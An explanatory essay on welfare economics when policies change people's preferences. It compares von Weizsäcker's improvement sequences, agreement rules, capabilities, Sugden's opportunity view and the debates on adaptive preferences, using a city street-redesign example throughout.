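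Suppose Ana agrees to pay Ben 25 euros a month for ten years in return for the cycle lane, which at first leaves each of them 5 euros a month better off. After two years of riding in heavy traffic, Ana enjoys cycling less and values the lane at only 15 euros a month. By her new preferences she is losing 10 euros a month, although she wasn't cheated and didn't miscalculate. Preference sovereignty requires the council to judge what is better for Ana by her own preferences, but the deal makes her better off by her earlier preferences and worse off by her later ones.

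### Do competitive markets stay efficient?

A central result of welfare economics is that trade in perfectly competitive markets leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The usual proof assumes that trade does not change what people want.

Herbert Gintis challenged the importance of this result in several works of the 1970s, including *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* (1972). If what people want closely matches what shops sell, the market deserves credit when producers have adjusted to people's wants. But people may instead have adjusted their wants to what is on sale, in which case the match shows only that the system is stable. Albert and Hahnel quote his complaint that judging institutions by preferences those institutions have formed makes "an arbitrary cut in a system of causal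 linkages".

Gintis also argued that people consider future prices when they choose which tastes to develop. They may learn to enjoy music if they expect concerts to be cheap, or take up gardening if they expect concerts to be expensive. More than one set of expectations could therefore prove correct. Gintis concluded that a planning board would have to guide expected prices.

In 1990 Albert and Hahnel showed that a market economy does not need such a board to be efficient, at least under ideal conditions. In their model, a person's satisfaction each year depends on what she does that year and on her character, which includes her skills, knowledge and values. Her character depends in turn on what she did in earlier years. She foresees all this and chooses the life with the highest total, which in simplified form is

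well-being over a life = U(activities in year 1, character in year 1) + U(activities in year 2, character in year 2) + …

A person's tastes may change every year while her ranking of whole lives stays the same. In that case, the usual proof that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal still works when applied to whole lives, if the other standard assumptions hold. One is that nobody's choices directly affect anyone else's well-being. A planning board could still matter for fairness, since one Pareto-optimal outcome may be much better for the poor than another.

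Albert and Hahnel themselves came to regard this result as "rather trivial". They had replaced changeable preferences over goods with a fixed ranking of lives. If Ben has such a ranking, he can say whether he would rather be a driver with a parking space or a cyclist with a lane, and the measuring problem disappears. But he may have no such ranking, and if he does, the council still has to find out what it is.

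Robert Pollak doubted that people's purchases reveal enough to judge a policy that changes their preferences. In articles including *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis* (1978), he examined how habits affect demand and welfare. Albert and Hahnel report his distinction between conditional preferences, which rank a person's options given the habits they already have, and unconditional preferences, which rank combinations of options and habits. When Ben buys a bicycle, we learn something about his conditional preferences, but to judge a policy that changes his habits we need his unconditional ones. Pollak concluded that economists could say very little about welfare when tastes change. He warned that if tastes are malleable enough, the claim that markets give people what they want may amount to saying that "people come to want what they get".

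Pollak also rejected an early proposal by von Weizsäcker, which ranks one situation above another if a person could reach it through a series of steps, each of which she prefers when she takes it. Suppose a non-smoker would never agree to smoke three packs a day but is willing to try half a pack. Once used to that, she prefers a whole pack, and so on until she smokes three. She preferred each step when she took it, but Pollak was unwilling to conclude that she is better off. He thought her willingness to take small steps showed only that she did not understand how her habit was forming.

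Albert and Hahnel agreed with him about the smoker, but replied that many people do understand how their choices will change them. This fits an adult who takes up the piano to enjoy music more, but it is a poor description of a child at school, or of anyone whose tastes change because of other people's decisions. Their efficiency result excludes direct effects of one person's choices on another's well-being, and they say that their book is not concerned with advertising. The result therefore does not cover the schools, broadcasters and governments that provide much of the evidence that preferences change.

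More usefully, Albert and Hahnel argue that if a market already overprices a good, people with foresight will develop other tastes, so the shortfall in consumption will grow over time and become harder to see. Suppose a concert costs 20 euros to provide but a ticket costs 25. At 20 euros, Ana would have gone to 20 concerts a year. At 25 euros, she goes to 16 in the first year and gives up her music lessons because she expects tickets to stay expensive. By the third year she goes to 9. If an economist then asks how many she would attend at 20 euros, she says 12. The economist puts the shortfall at 3 concerts a year, but she would be going to 11 more if tickets had always cost 20 euros.

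The economist can't discover the other 8 by asking Ana what she wants now, because she no longer wants them. Albert and Hahnel judge institutions partly by the kind of people they produce, and favor institutions that foster self-management, solidarity and variety.

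## What could replace given preferences as the standard?

Albert and Hahnel respond to the problem of changing preferences by judging institutions partly by the people they produce. Economists have worked out several other standards in detail, and VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* points out that these lead to different conclusions. The differences are easiest to see if we apply each standard to the same case.

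Suppose a city plans to redesign its streets over ten years, turning most of its parking spaces into cycle routes. The current streets let Ben make 40 car trips and 10 bicycle trips a month, and the new ones will let him make 20 car trips and 30 bicycle trips. He now prefers the current streets, but after a few years with the new ones he would prefer those.

Something similar happened in Ljubljana, the capital of Slovenia. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), an article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, reports that the city announced a plan in 2007 that included closing its centre to cars. Many residents objected, but approval was high once the closure was in place. Some of the objectors may simply have learned that the closure did not put shops out of business, in which case their tastes need not have changed. The harder case is one like Ben's, in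 which people know the facts from the start and their tastes change anyway.

### Following preferences as they change

Von Weizsäcker keeps people's own preferences as the standard and looks for a ranking that holds however those preferences change. He starts with an exact definition of status-quo-favouring preferences. Take any two situations, x and y. If a person who is used to x prefers y, she must still prefer y once she is used to y. Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris, for example, must still prefer Paris after moving there. If "≻x" stands for the preferences of someone used to x, then

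if y ≻x x, then y ≻y x.

The same must hold when she ranks y at least as high as x. A person whose preferences never change meets this definition, so von Weizsäcker presents his theory as a generalisation of the traditional one. Although Ben favours whichever streets he has, he can meet it too, because the definition restricts only the changes that a person wants beforehand.

An improvement sequence is a series of changes, each of which the person prefers by the preferences she has when it comes. Ben rejects the redesign if the city offers it all at once, but he might accept it in stages. A simplified version of von Weizsäcker's own example with two goods shows how. Suppose Ben dislikes being short of either kind of trip, and minds more about the kind he is used to. His dissatisfaction with any set of streets is

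(% of past trips by car ÷ car trips now possible) + (% of past trips by bicycle ÷ bicycle trips now possible).

He prefers the streets with the lower score. When 80 per cent of his past trips have been by car, the old streets score 80/40 + 20/10 = 4 and the new ones 80/20 + 20/30 = 4.67, so he prefers the old ones. Once he is used to the new streets, only 40 per cent of his past trips are by car. The new streets then score 40/20 + 60/30 = 4 and the old ones 40/40 + 60/10 = 7, so he prefers the new ones. The city could also move from the old streets to the new ones in three stages, letting him get used to each.

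| Streets Ben is used to | Car trips | Bicycle trips | Dissatisfaction if they stay | Dissatisfaction with the next stage | Car trips × bicycle trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old streets | 40 | 10 | 4.00 | 3.93 | 400 |
| After stage one | 32 | 14 | 4.35 | 4.23 | 448 |
| After stage two | 25 | 21 | 4.35 | 4.24 | 525 |
| New streets | 20 | 30 | 4.00 | – | 600 |

Ben wants every stage when it comes. The dissatisfaction scores can't be compared between rows, because his tastes differ from row to row, but the last column has the same meaning throughout. If we write out the comparison he makes at each stage and cancel his total number of past trips, he accepts a change only if

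(old car trips ÷ new car trips) + (old bicycle trips ÷ new bicycle trips) < 2.

Two positive numbers that add up to less than 2 multiply to less than 1, so the product of car trips and bicycle trips rises with every change Ben accepts. It rises from 400 to 600 over the three stages, and no series of changes he would accept, however small each one is, could bring it back to 400. By von Weizsäcker's standard, the new streets are better for him, even though he now prefers the old ones.

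### Why improvements don't go round in circles

Von Weizsäcker's Theorem 1 extends this result to other preferences. If they favour the status quo and meet three conditions, no improvement sequence returns to its starting point. The first condition, continuity, means that a very small change in the options or in a person's tastes never reverses a definite preference. Another, non-satiation, means that she always prefers a situation that gives her more of every good she now has, whatever she is used to.

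Regularity concerns indifference curves, each of which joins the combinations of two goods that a person ranks equally. It requires that the curves through one combination for two different sets of tastes either coincide or meet only at that point. With more than two goods, it also requires that a person who would go from x to y and then from y to z be willing to go from x to z by way of some mixture of the two.

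Von Weizsäcker gives a short proof for a special case. Suppose we could measure satisfaction in numbers that are comparable between different tastes, and that a person is most satisfied with any situation once she is used to it. Each change she accepts then raises her satisfaction at once, and getting used to it can only raise it further. Since her satisfaction rises with every change, she can't end up where she began. But we can't get comparable numbers from people's choices, so the full proof doesn't use them. It replaces a long sequence of changes with one that passes only through combinations of the first and last situations, and then shows that this simpler sequence can't return to its starting point.

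Theorem 2 runs in the other direction. It assumes that no improvement sequence forms a circle, and that a person who faces the same prices with the same income for long enough ends up buying the same things, whatever tastes she began with. If her preferences are also continuous and non-satiated, there is a fixed "quasi-utility function", V, such that

V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

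In Ben's case, V is the number of car trips multiplied by the number of bicycle trips. The proof relies on what people buy in the long run. If a person eventually settles on y when she could afford x, an improvement sequence leads from x to y. The theorem assumes that improvements never form a circle, so her long-run purchases can't form one either. The economists Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker had already shown that purchases without circles reveal a consistent ranking, and V represents that ranking.

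A council can therefore estimate V from what people buy once they have had time to adjust. Von Weizsäcker argues that cost-benefit analysis remains meaningful if analysts measure long-run demand, which can differ a good deal from demand in the first year. If the price of driving rose by 10 per cent relative to cycling, Ben's ratio of car trips to bicycle trips would fall by about 5 per cent at first and by about 10 per cent in the long run.

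The theory has important limits. On the same streets, a lifelong driver may keep driving while a lifelong cyclist keeps cycling. Long-run demand then depends on people's initial habits, and Theorem 2 no longer applies. Von Weizsäcker expects that people in this position will often settle on an option better than any nearby alternative but not the best available. He also assumes, in his main model, that a person's tastes depend only on her own past consumption. If the city campaigns for cycling, V itself may change.

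The theory also fails if people want whatever they lack. If Ben always preferred the version of his street that he didn't have, his improvements would lead back to where he started, and no V could represent them. Von Weizsäcker allows for an ordinary taste for variety, such as alternating between meat and fish, by measuring consumption over a period long enough to include both. This works less well for streets, which take years to rebuild.

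### Would Ben agree to the whole journey?

The theorems establish which situations Ben could reach through changes he would accept, but not that the last situation is better for him. To conclude that it is, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom, which holds that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even when they know their preferences will change along the way.

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg finds this plausible for someone learning the piano but less so for someone getting used to alcohol or tobacco. Pollak had made much the same objection with his smoker. The council can test the axiom for the streets by showing residents the finished plan and asking whether they would accept the stages leading to it. Ben might say yes. But a non-smoker who could see that the sequence ends at three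 packs a day would probably refuse the first half pack, and V would then be a poor guide to what is good for him.

Vanberg also objects that V could justify coercion. If V shows that the new streets are "truly" better for Ben, an official could impose them tomorrow over his protests, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. Yet von Weizsäcker defines liberty as a situation in which a person's choice is legitimate simply because that person made it. The city can avoid most of the coercion by building in stages and asking for consent at each one. But the redesign is then justified mainly by Ben's consent, and V only predicts that he will give it.

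### Requiring old and new preferences to agree

A more cautious planner could call a change better only if people prefer it under both their current preferences and those they would have afterwards. This agreement rule doesn't compare old tastes with new ones, so it needs neither V nor the Improvement Axiom. It can settle some of the earlier cases, since Ana and Ben's cycle lane passes the cost-benefit test under both sets of preferences and Dixit and Norman's advertising fails under both. But it can't settle whether cutting emissions from 60 tons to 25 is better, because the residents' original and later preferences conflict.

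The agreement rule gives no verdict on the redesign either, because Ben opposes it now and would favor it later. Suppose the city decides to leave him 25 car trips a month and still has to choose the number of bicycle trips. He needs at least 26 bicycle trips to be better off than he is now by his present preferences, but only 14 by the preferences he would have afterwards. The rule rejects plans that provide 13 or fewer, approves plans that provide 26 or more, and gives no verdict on plans that provide 14 to 25. Von Weizsäcker's ranking has a single dividing line, at 16. If the city leaves Ben only 20 car trips, the agreement rule will never approve the plan, however many bicycle trips it provides.

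When preferences favour the status quo, people who want a change beforehand will also want it afterwards. The rule then approves exactly the changes residents already want, just as following their present preferences would.

A planner could still reach a verdict by giving the later preferences more weight, perhaps because people will live with the new streets longer than they lived with the old ones. But that is a moral judgment that people's preferences don't supply. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, reach a similar conclusion about people who can't rank all their options. They find that any method that still produces a complete ranking has to make a substantive choice about how to compare options those people couldn't compare.

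### Happiness, capabilities and virtue

Instead of relying on preferences, the council could judge the streets by something else it thinks is good for people. Happiness is the obvious candidate, because surveys can measure it before and after the change. But *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that institutions shape the aspirations people judge their lives against. Suppose Ben rates his life 7 out of 10 both before and after the redesign. The streets may have made no difference to him, or they may have improved his life while also leading him to expect more from it. The policy can therefore change the standard behind people's reported happiness, much as it can change their preferences.

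Capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what people are able to do and be, are less sensitive to people's expectations. By this standard, the redesign helps a ten-year-old who can now cycle to school alone, and harms an old man who can't walk from the nearest remaining parking space to his doctor. Both judgments hold whether or not the child enjoys cycling or the man has resigned himself to staying at home. But the council still has to decide which capabilities matter and how much of one makes up for the loss of another.

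A planner could also evaluate preferences themselves. A moral evaluation function gives each policy a score for how far it encourages virtues such as patience or concern for others. The planner can then combine this with a score for preference satisfaction:

total = (1 − k) × satisfaction + k × moral score,

where k, between 0 and 1, is the weight on virtue. Suppose the redesign lowers satisfaction by 10 points, by the residents' present preferences, and raises the moral score by 20 because drivers become more considerate. It passes if k is more than one third. The formula makes the council's assumptions visible, but it gives no reason to choose one value of k over another, or to think that cyclists are more virtuous than drivers.

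All three standards can be criticized as paternalistic. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that defining welfare in advance may violate normative individualism, which they consider arguably the most desirable value to keep. The criticism is strongest for virtue, since a council that scores Ben's character is telling him what sort of person to be. It is weaker for capabilities, because a city that makes cycling safe leaves him free not to cycle.

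The charge also doesn't apply to everything the council might do with such a standard. If Hausman and McPherson are right that preferences are only evidence of welfare, the council can use health records and happiness surveys as further evidence without claiming to know better than Ben in general. It can't avoid the problem by leaving the streets alone, because the old streets shaped his preferences too. These points justify keeping and publishing such measures, but not overruling Ben whenever the measures conflict with his preferences.

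### Opportunities instead of preferences

In *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, Sugden proposes that economists stop trying to measure welfare and instead judge institutions by the opportunities they give people. He is one of several economists who have moved in this direction, according to *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022). On this view, Ben has reason to value being able to get whatever he wants and is willing to pay for, when he wants it, even if his wants are inconsistent or short-lived.

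Sugden supports the proposal with a result he calls the Strong Market Opportunity Theorem. It describes a competitive market in which each good has a single price and the amount people want to buy equals the amount they want to sell. In such a market, any group of people already has the opportunity to make every exchange among themselves that they might want, except exchanges that plainly waste somebody's money.

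Suppose a bicycle sells for 300 euros and a scooter for 200, and Ana considers swapping her bicycle for Ben's scooter. She would do better to sell the bicycle, buy a scooter and keep the remaining 100 euros. If Ben adds 100 euros, nobody loses, but each could have made the same exchange at market prices. The same is true for any number of people and goods, because an exchange doesn't change the total market value of what they own. If one person ends up with goods worth more, someone else ends up with goods worth less and could have done better in the market.

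The usual proof that markets are efficient assumes that people have consistent preferences. Sugden's proof assumes only that they never want to waste money in this obvious way. It also extends to several periods, so a man who wants a scooter in spring and a bicycle in summer can get each when he wants it.

Sugden accepts that firms create some of the wants they satisfy. He discusses a Cinnabon bakery in an airport, which Thaler and Sunstein treat as a source of temptation and the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller treat as manipulation. A tired traveller whose flight is delayed smells cinnamon and wants a bun. Sugden holds that the traveller has reason to value the chance to buy one, even if the smell created the desire and the firm intended it to. Businesses find new gains from trade partly by drawing people's attention to things they had not thought of wanting, and he regards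 persuasion without deception as a normal part of a free society.

This is a good defence of the bun, which the traveller can walk past, but it is much less help with the streets. Ben can't buy his own road layout, and the same strip of road can't be both a parking space and a cycle lane. The theorem concerns goods that people trade individually, and Sugden lists public goods among the cases that the idealised market leaves out. The redesign would be a clear gain if it gave Ben 30 bicycle trips and still let him make 40 car trips, but it gives him some opportunities and takes away others. Counting options can't settle which set is better, and a planner who asks which opportunities Ben values more is relying on his preferences again.

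People also do not always want more options. A man trying to give up smoking may be glad that his local shop has stopped selling cigarettes, and someone who must choose among fifty pension funds may pick one at random and feel that he hardly made the decision himself. Sen distinguishes between the opportunity aspect of freedom, which concerns what people can achieve, and its process aspect, which includes whether they make their own decisions without interference. He also values the freedom to examine and revise one's preferences. A person might reasonably accept fewer options in return for more control over how she chooses.

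For the redesign, process freedom would require the council to publish its traffic forecasts, give opponents a fair hearing and perhaps close a few streets for a trial month, so that residents could find out what they think before deciding. These are good ways to make decisions, but they don't show which streets are better, because Ben could reflect carefully and reject the redesign now, then reflect just as carefully in five years and defend it. The patients who kept their choices after learning about the pre-ticked boxes also had a chance to reconsider.

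Since Ben can't choose his street alone, a defender of free choice has to ask who should choose it and how. Vanberg describes choice individualism, the view that people should make their own choices regardless of which option is "truly" better for them. He also cites the economist James Buchanan, who compared the rules by which groups decide rather than deriving a single ranking for society. On that approach, the redesign is legitimate if it results from a procedure that residents consent to. This leaves open whether the redesign makes Ben better off, but Buchanan doesn't think that question needs an answer.

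### Treating changing preferences as a range

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* combines several of these ideas. It begins with small matters, where it handles inconsistent choices by checking which one fits better with the person's other attitudes. Simon picks cake in the cafeteria, but when he is training for a marathon he regrets this and says he prefers fruit. His regret and his ambition both favour the fruit. The method works because moving the cake in the cafeteria doesn't change his wish to run a marathon.

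A large intervention may also change those other attitudes. When a city closes its centre to cars, residents may come to enjoy being outdoors more, or care less about getting to work quickly. Their old preference for driving and their new preference for cycling would each fit the attitudes they held at the time, so the method gives no reason to favour one over the other.

The article therefore proposes treating a person's changing preferences as a single imprecise preference, which gives a range of values. It builds on Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which gave such a range for Ana when she valued the cycle lane at 10 or 30 euros a month depending on how the survey began. As under that rule, the planner first discards choices based on a mistake.

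Often the range is too wide to give an answer. Suppose the government is considering requiring an energy-saving appliance that gives its owner an equal chance of gaining 1,500 euros or losing 1,000. If people count losses and gains equally, it is worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 250 euros. If they count losses double, it is worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 2,000 = −250 euros. In such cases, the article follows Hausman and McPherson in treating preferences as evidence of welfare, and lets the planner use other evidence too, such as a trial that measures well-being directly. But it also uses the range as a limit, so the planner shouldn't impose a policy based on other evidence if people would reject it under all the conditions that count.

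Suppose Ben would now pay 40 euros a month to stop the redesign but would later pay 60 to keep it, so his range runs from −40 to +60. If evidence on health and stress puts the benefit to him at 20 euros a month, the council can use that figure because it falls within that range. If instead he would still pay 10 euros a month to get rid of the new streets after years of using them, his range is −40 to −10, and even strong evidence of better health would not justify imposing them on him for his own good.

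This gives the council more guidance than the agreement rule and Ben more protection than a happiness standard alone. His preferences may not really be imprecise, however. Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that people's attitudes are often fuzzy although economists model them as precise. That fits Ana if she can't say exactly what the lane is worth to her. But Ben may be quite certain that he wants to keep his parking space, and equally certain five years later that he is glad it has gone. The article defends its description of such cases mainly on the practical ground that it lets welfare analysis continue.

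A more serious problem is that the city can widen the range by its actions. The worse limit comes from Ben's present preferences, but the better one comes from the preferences the redesign gives him. A city that is good at changing tastes can therefore bring almost any project within the permitted range. The planner can exclude preferences that rest on false beliefs, but a successful campaign may change what Ben enjoys without giving him any false beliefs.

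### Verdicts and costs

| Standard | Verdict on the redesign | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Reject it | Protects whatever streets a city happens to have |
| Von Weizsäcker's V | Accept it | Fails if people seek novelty or would refuse the whole journey |
| Agreement of old and new preferences | None | Can't approve changes that people come to like only afterwards |
| Happiness, capabilities or virtue | Depends on the evidence and the weights | The council must defend its standard to people who reject it |
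| Opportunity | None, because Ben gains some options and loses others | Can't weigh one opportunity against another |
| A range, with other evidence | Accept it if the evidence is favourable | A city that changes tastes also widens the range |

The standards that make the fewest assumptions fail to reach a verdict. A council could reasonably begin with the agreement rule, since a plan that people oppose both before and after it is carried out is hard to defend as good for them. When people's preferences before and after differ, the council would do best to build in stages, let residents vote on each stage after showing them the finished plan, and measure health and access to services throughout. This gives Ben a chance to stop the redesign while it is still cheap to reverse, and it gives the council evidence that doesn't depend on his getting used to the result.

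Staging helps less when the change is hard to divide or undo. A city can add cycle routes one at a time and see whether people like them, but passengers can't try a metro line until the tunnel is finished. For the metro, the council has to rely on forecasts of what people will come to want, and these often come from the officials who want to build the tunnel.

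## Does it matter how a preference was formed?

If a city teaches its residents to want a metro and then justifies the metro by what they want, it is relying on evidence it created. Perhaps a planner should find out how a preference arose before counting it. Economists argued about this around 1960 with regard to consumer goods. Philosophers later considered people who want little because they have never been able to get much.

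### Galbraith and Hayek on learned wants

John Kenneth Galbraith objected to the usual defence of economic growth, that more production satisfies more wants. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, he argued that in rich countries production creates many of the wants it satisfies. People want what they see their neighbours own, and firms create wants by advertising. He compared economists who overlook this to a man who raises money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor keeps them full by knocking people down with his car.

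Galbraith concluded that we can't assume people are better off when output is higher. Suppose a household owns 8 of the 10 things it wants, and ten years later it owns 12 of the 14 things it wants. It still lacks two things, but the share it owns has risen from 80 to 86 per cent. Whether it is better off depends on which measure we use, and we can't tell which to use from the household's own ranking of goods.

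Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denied that a learned want is therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted to read Jane Austen before there were novels, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature. Galbraith's argument would imply that literature and music have little value.

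Hayek also accused Galbraith of blurring the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Every firm tries to make people want its product, but it competes with other firms and with the example of friends and neighbours, so no single firm decides what anyone wants. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people want.

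Hayek was right that a preference isn't discredited just because society shaped it. Galbraith went too far in arguing that a want can't be urgent if someone has to persuade us of it. People may badly need a vaccine even if health officials have to persuade them to get it.

But Hayek's example works because his readers already believe that novels are worth wanting. The fact that novels created a taste for novels doesn't show this, any more than a taste for a new chocolate bar shows that the bar was worth inventing. So a weaker version of Galbraith's claim still holds: if production creates a want, satisfying that want is poor evidence that the production made people better off, and anyone defending the production needs a further reason. Dixit and Norman's case against advertising avoids this dispute because it holds whether we judge by consumers' tastes before the advertising or after it.

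Hayek's reply is convincing for a shopper who sees advertisements from hundreds of firms. It is less convincing for a pupil with one curriculum, or for a citizen whose government controls the only television channel.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Jon Elster (1982) pointed out that a planner who judges welfare by preferences would see no loss of welfare in excluding the fox from the grapes, because the fox doesn't want them. Yet the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them. Elster called such preferences adaptive, in a narrower sense than von Weizsäcker's.

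Suppose Grace grows up in a village where girls have to leave school at fourteen. At sixteen she would pay 40 euros a month for an evening class that costs 30 euros a month to provide. At thirty she says that study is not for women like her, and she would pay nothing for the same class. The class would have passed a cost-benefit test when she was sixteen, but it fails now. As the village continues to exclude women from education, they become less willing to pay for it, so their loss appears smaller in the analysis.

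Elster objected to only some of the ways people adjust their wants to what is possible. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking about the facts. He may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is sour grapes. Or he may recognise his frustration and deliberately learn to enjoy the leisure his present job allows. Elster called this last response character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy, which means roughly that a person's wants are their own. Sour grapes, by contrast, relieves frustration without the person being aware of it.

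According to Elster, people who adapt unconsciously tend to devalue what they can't have and give up more than they need to, while people who plan their characters tend to value what they can have more highly. He also tentatively proposed, as a test, that when someone's options shrink, she may become indifferent between two things but should not reverse her ranking of them. By this test, Grace's preference is suspect if she longed for a school place at sixteen and would now refuse a free one. But she may have acquired good reasons to refuse, such as a business to run, so the planner would need to ask her.

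Freeing people from adaptive preferences can make them less content. Elster imagined that the Industrial Revolution had raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them, leaving them more frustrated. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to call this a change for the worse. Elster disagreed because he thought a gain in autonomy can sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He admitted that his argument had a gap, because some of the frustration might have come from unrealistic expectations instead of new wants.

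### Contentment among deprived people

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes Elster's complaint about autonomy from the objections of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen and Nussbaum mainly worry that contentment can hide deprivation. A person who has been poor for years may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop hoping for anything better. If a government measures welfare by satisfaction, it will underestimate her deprivation.

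Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one widow in forty. Widows were among the most neglected people in Bengal, so Sen thought they reported less illness because they had come to regard poor health as normal.

Nussbaum, who discusses the problem in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), has described severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not protested, because they knew no other way of living. After a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation, they became more discontented and began to demand better services.

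These examples give a government good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys alone. They are weaker evidence that deprived people have different *preferences*. The widows were describing their health, not ranking one life above another, and some may have been reluctant to complain. The women in Andhra Pradesh made a factual mistake when they did not think of themselves as malnourished. Harsanyi's correction for missing information would deal with that without any theory of adaptation. Grace's case is harder because she knows what school is.

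### The charge of condescension

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, argues that well-meaning outsiders often misread poor women's choices. They may mistake making the best of a bad situation for liking it. If Grace has learned to run a market stall because no school would take her, her work shows how she ranks the options she has, not what she thinks of school. Outsiders may also overlook a forced trade-off. Khader discusses a woman who risks HIV infection to avoid angering her husband. She takes that risk because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused him, not because she undervalues her health. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

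Khader also rejects the idea that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, because it treats a problem with their circumstances as a problem with their minds. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a basic level of flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that did not support flourishing, and if that person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. She thinks aid workers should start with only a vague and minimal idea of flourishing and work out the rest with the women concerned.

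A reviewer of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Khader's argument may show that it is disrespectful to tell a woman she lacks autonomy, but not that she has it. The reviewer also asks why we should call a preference adaptive if the person's options are bad but the preference itself is not.

Both objections seem right, but Khader's practical advice still holds. A planner who asks Grace what she would choose if the school were open will make fewer mistakes than one who infers it from her life at the market stall. A drawback of Khader's definition is that it makes flourishing the main condition, so it depends mostly on what a preference is for rather than how it arose. Khader's third condition also depends on a forecast, and planners who expect to persuade Grace may be judging their own influence rather than her interests.

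Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, defends adapting our preferences to what is possible. Suppose a runner injures her knee, gives up hope of racing and comes to prefer swimming. She has adapted to a loss of options, but it would be strange to call her irrational. Bruckner holds that a preference like hers is worth pursuing if she would endorse it on reflection. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he adds that she must reflect on how the preference formed as well as on what she prefers.

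*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that only some of these preferences involve an error in reasoning. People make the error when they change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference, as the fox would if he began to call any grape he couldn't reach "sour". The runner doesn't make this error if she simply finds that she enjoys the water.

Bruckner's argument is convincing about how the runner should live, but it gives a planner much less guidance. Grace may be right to enjoy the life she has, but her enjoyment would still be a poor reason to keep women out of the school.

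### Five tests of a sound origin

These arguments suggest several tests for whether to trust a preference. We can compare the tests by applying each one to three people. Ana's parents sent her to piano lessons at six and made her practise, and she now loves music. Ben craves a brand of chocolate after months of seeing advertisements in which friends share it, but he finds the craving a nuisance. Grace says on reflection that she is glad she left school.

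| Test | Ana's love of music | Ben's craving | Grace's resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deceived the person | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The influence does not depend on the person's being unaware of it | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The person endorses the preference on reflection | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The person had reasonable alternatives at the time | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Nobody shaped the preference for their own benefit | Fails | Fails | Passes |

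Many people would trust Ana's preference and doubt the other two. A rule that discounts preferences formed through deception is too lenient to explain this, because the advertisements made no false claims and the school truthfully told Grace that it would not admit her. The rule can also be too strict. If Ana's mother had got her to the first lesson by pretending that the piano is easy, that would be a bad reason to discount her love of music thirty years later.

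Colburn (2011) proposes the second test in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. He thinks requiring people to be aware of how their preferences form would be too demanding, since we rarely become hungry or sleepy on purpose. He objects only to covert influences, which explain a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about them. In his example, a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the viewers leave wanting ice cream. If someone tells them why, they must either find another reason for wanting it or disown the desire.

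Ben's craving fails this test if it depends on an association with friendship that he would find ridiculous once he noticed it. Grace fails if, like the fox, she believes that she turned against school because of what school is like. Ana passes, because her lessons explain her taste even though she knows all about them.

Colburn's test is the only one of the five that matches the common verdict on all three cases, but it gives the wrong result in others. Bruckner argues that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with covertly formed preferences, and suspects him of confusing causes with justifications. Colburn also overlooks the difference between why a preference began and why the person keeps it. Suppose Ana first came to like the piano because she envied her cousin, though she never noticed the envy and would have been ashamed of it. Her preference had a covert origin, but she has since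 heard a great deal of music and now has better reasons for loving the piano. Colburn's test can also be too lenient. If Grace had deliberately trained herself not to want an education, her preference would pass, but the school's exclusion of her would be just as unjust.

Endorsement works well for Ben, who wishes he didn't crave the chocolate, but badly for Grace, because the village that excluded her may also have taught her the standards she uses to judge her own preferences. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she wanted to. If we go by her considered wishes, she should suppress her reluctance, yet the reluctance looks more like her own view than the wish does. Bruckner's stricter version would require Grace to consider that she lost interest in school after it turned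 her away. That might change her mind, but it won't if she believes that schools are right to turn girls away.

Elster proposed a test based on alternatives. If someone wants to do something and knows that she is free not to do it, then necessity did not create the want. But he added that the want could still have other disreputable causes. Ben passes the test because he could have bought any of the other bars in the shop, but the advertisements still influenced him. Failing the test doesn't prove much either. Ana had no choice about her lessons, and a girl who had to leave school at fourteen might have left even if she had been free to stay.

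The last test correctly flags the chocolate company, but it also flags the piano teacher, who earns her living from lessons. It doesn't flag Grace's case. Employers may gain from women who expect little, but Elster argued that people resign themselves because constant frustration is hard to bear, not because others gain from it, and that rulers who tried to produce resignation would probably fail. We could instead ask whether the person who shaped a preference cared about the effect on the person who holds it. That would clear most piano teachers, but also a sincere official who is wrong about what is good for Grace.

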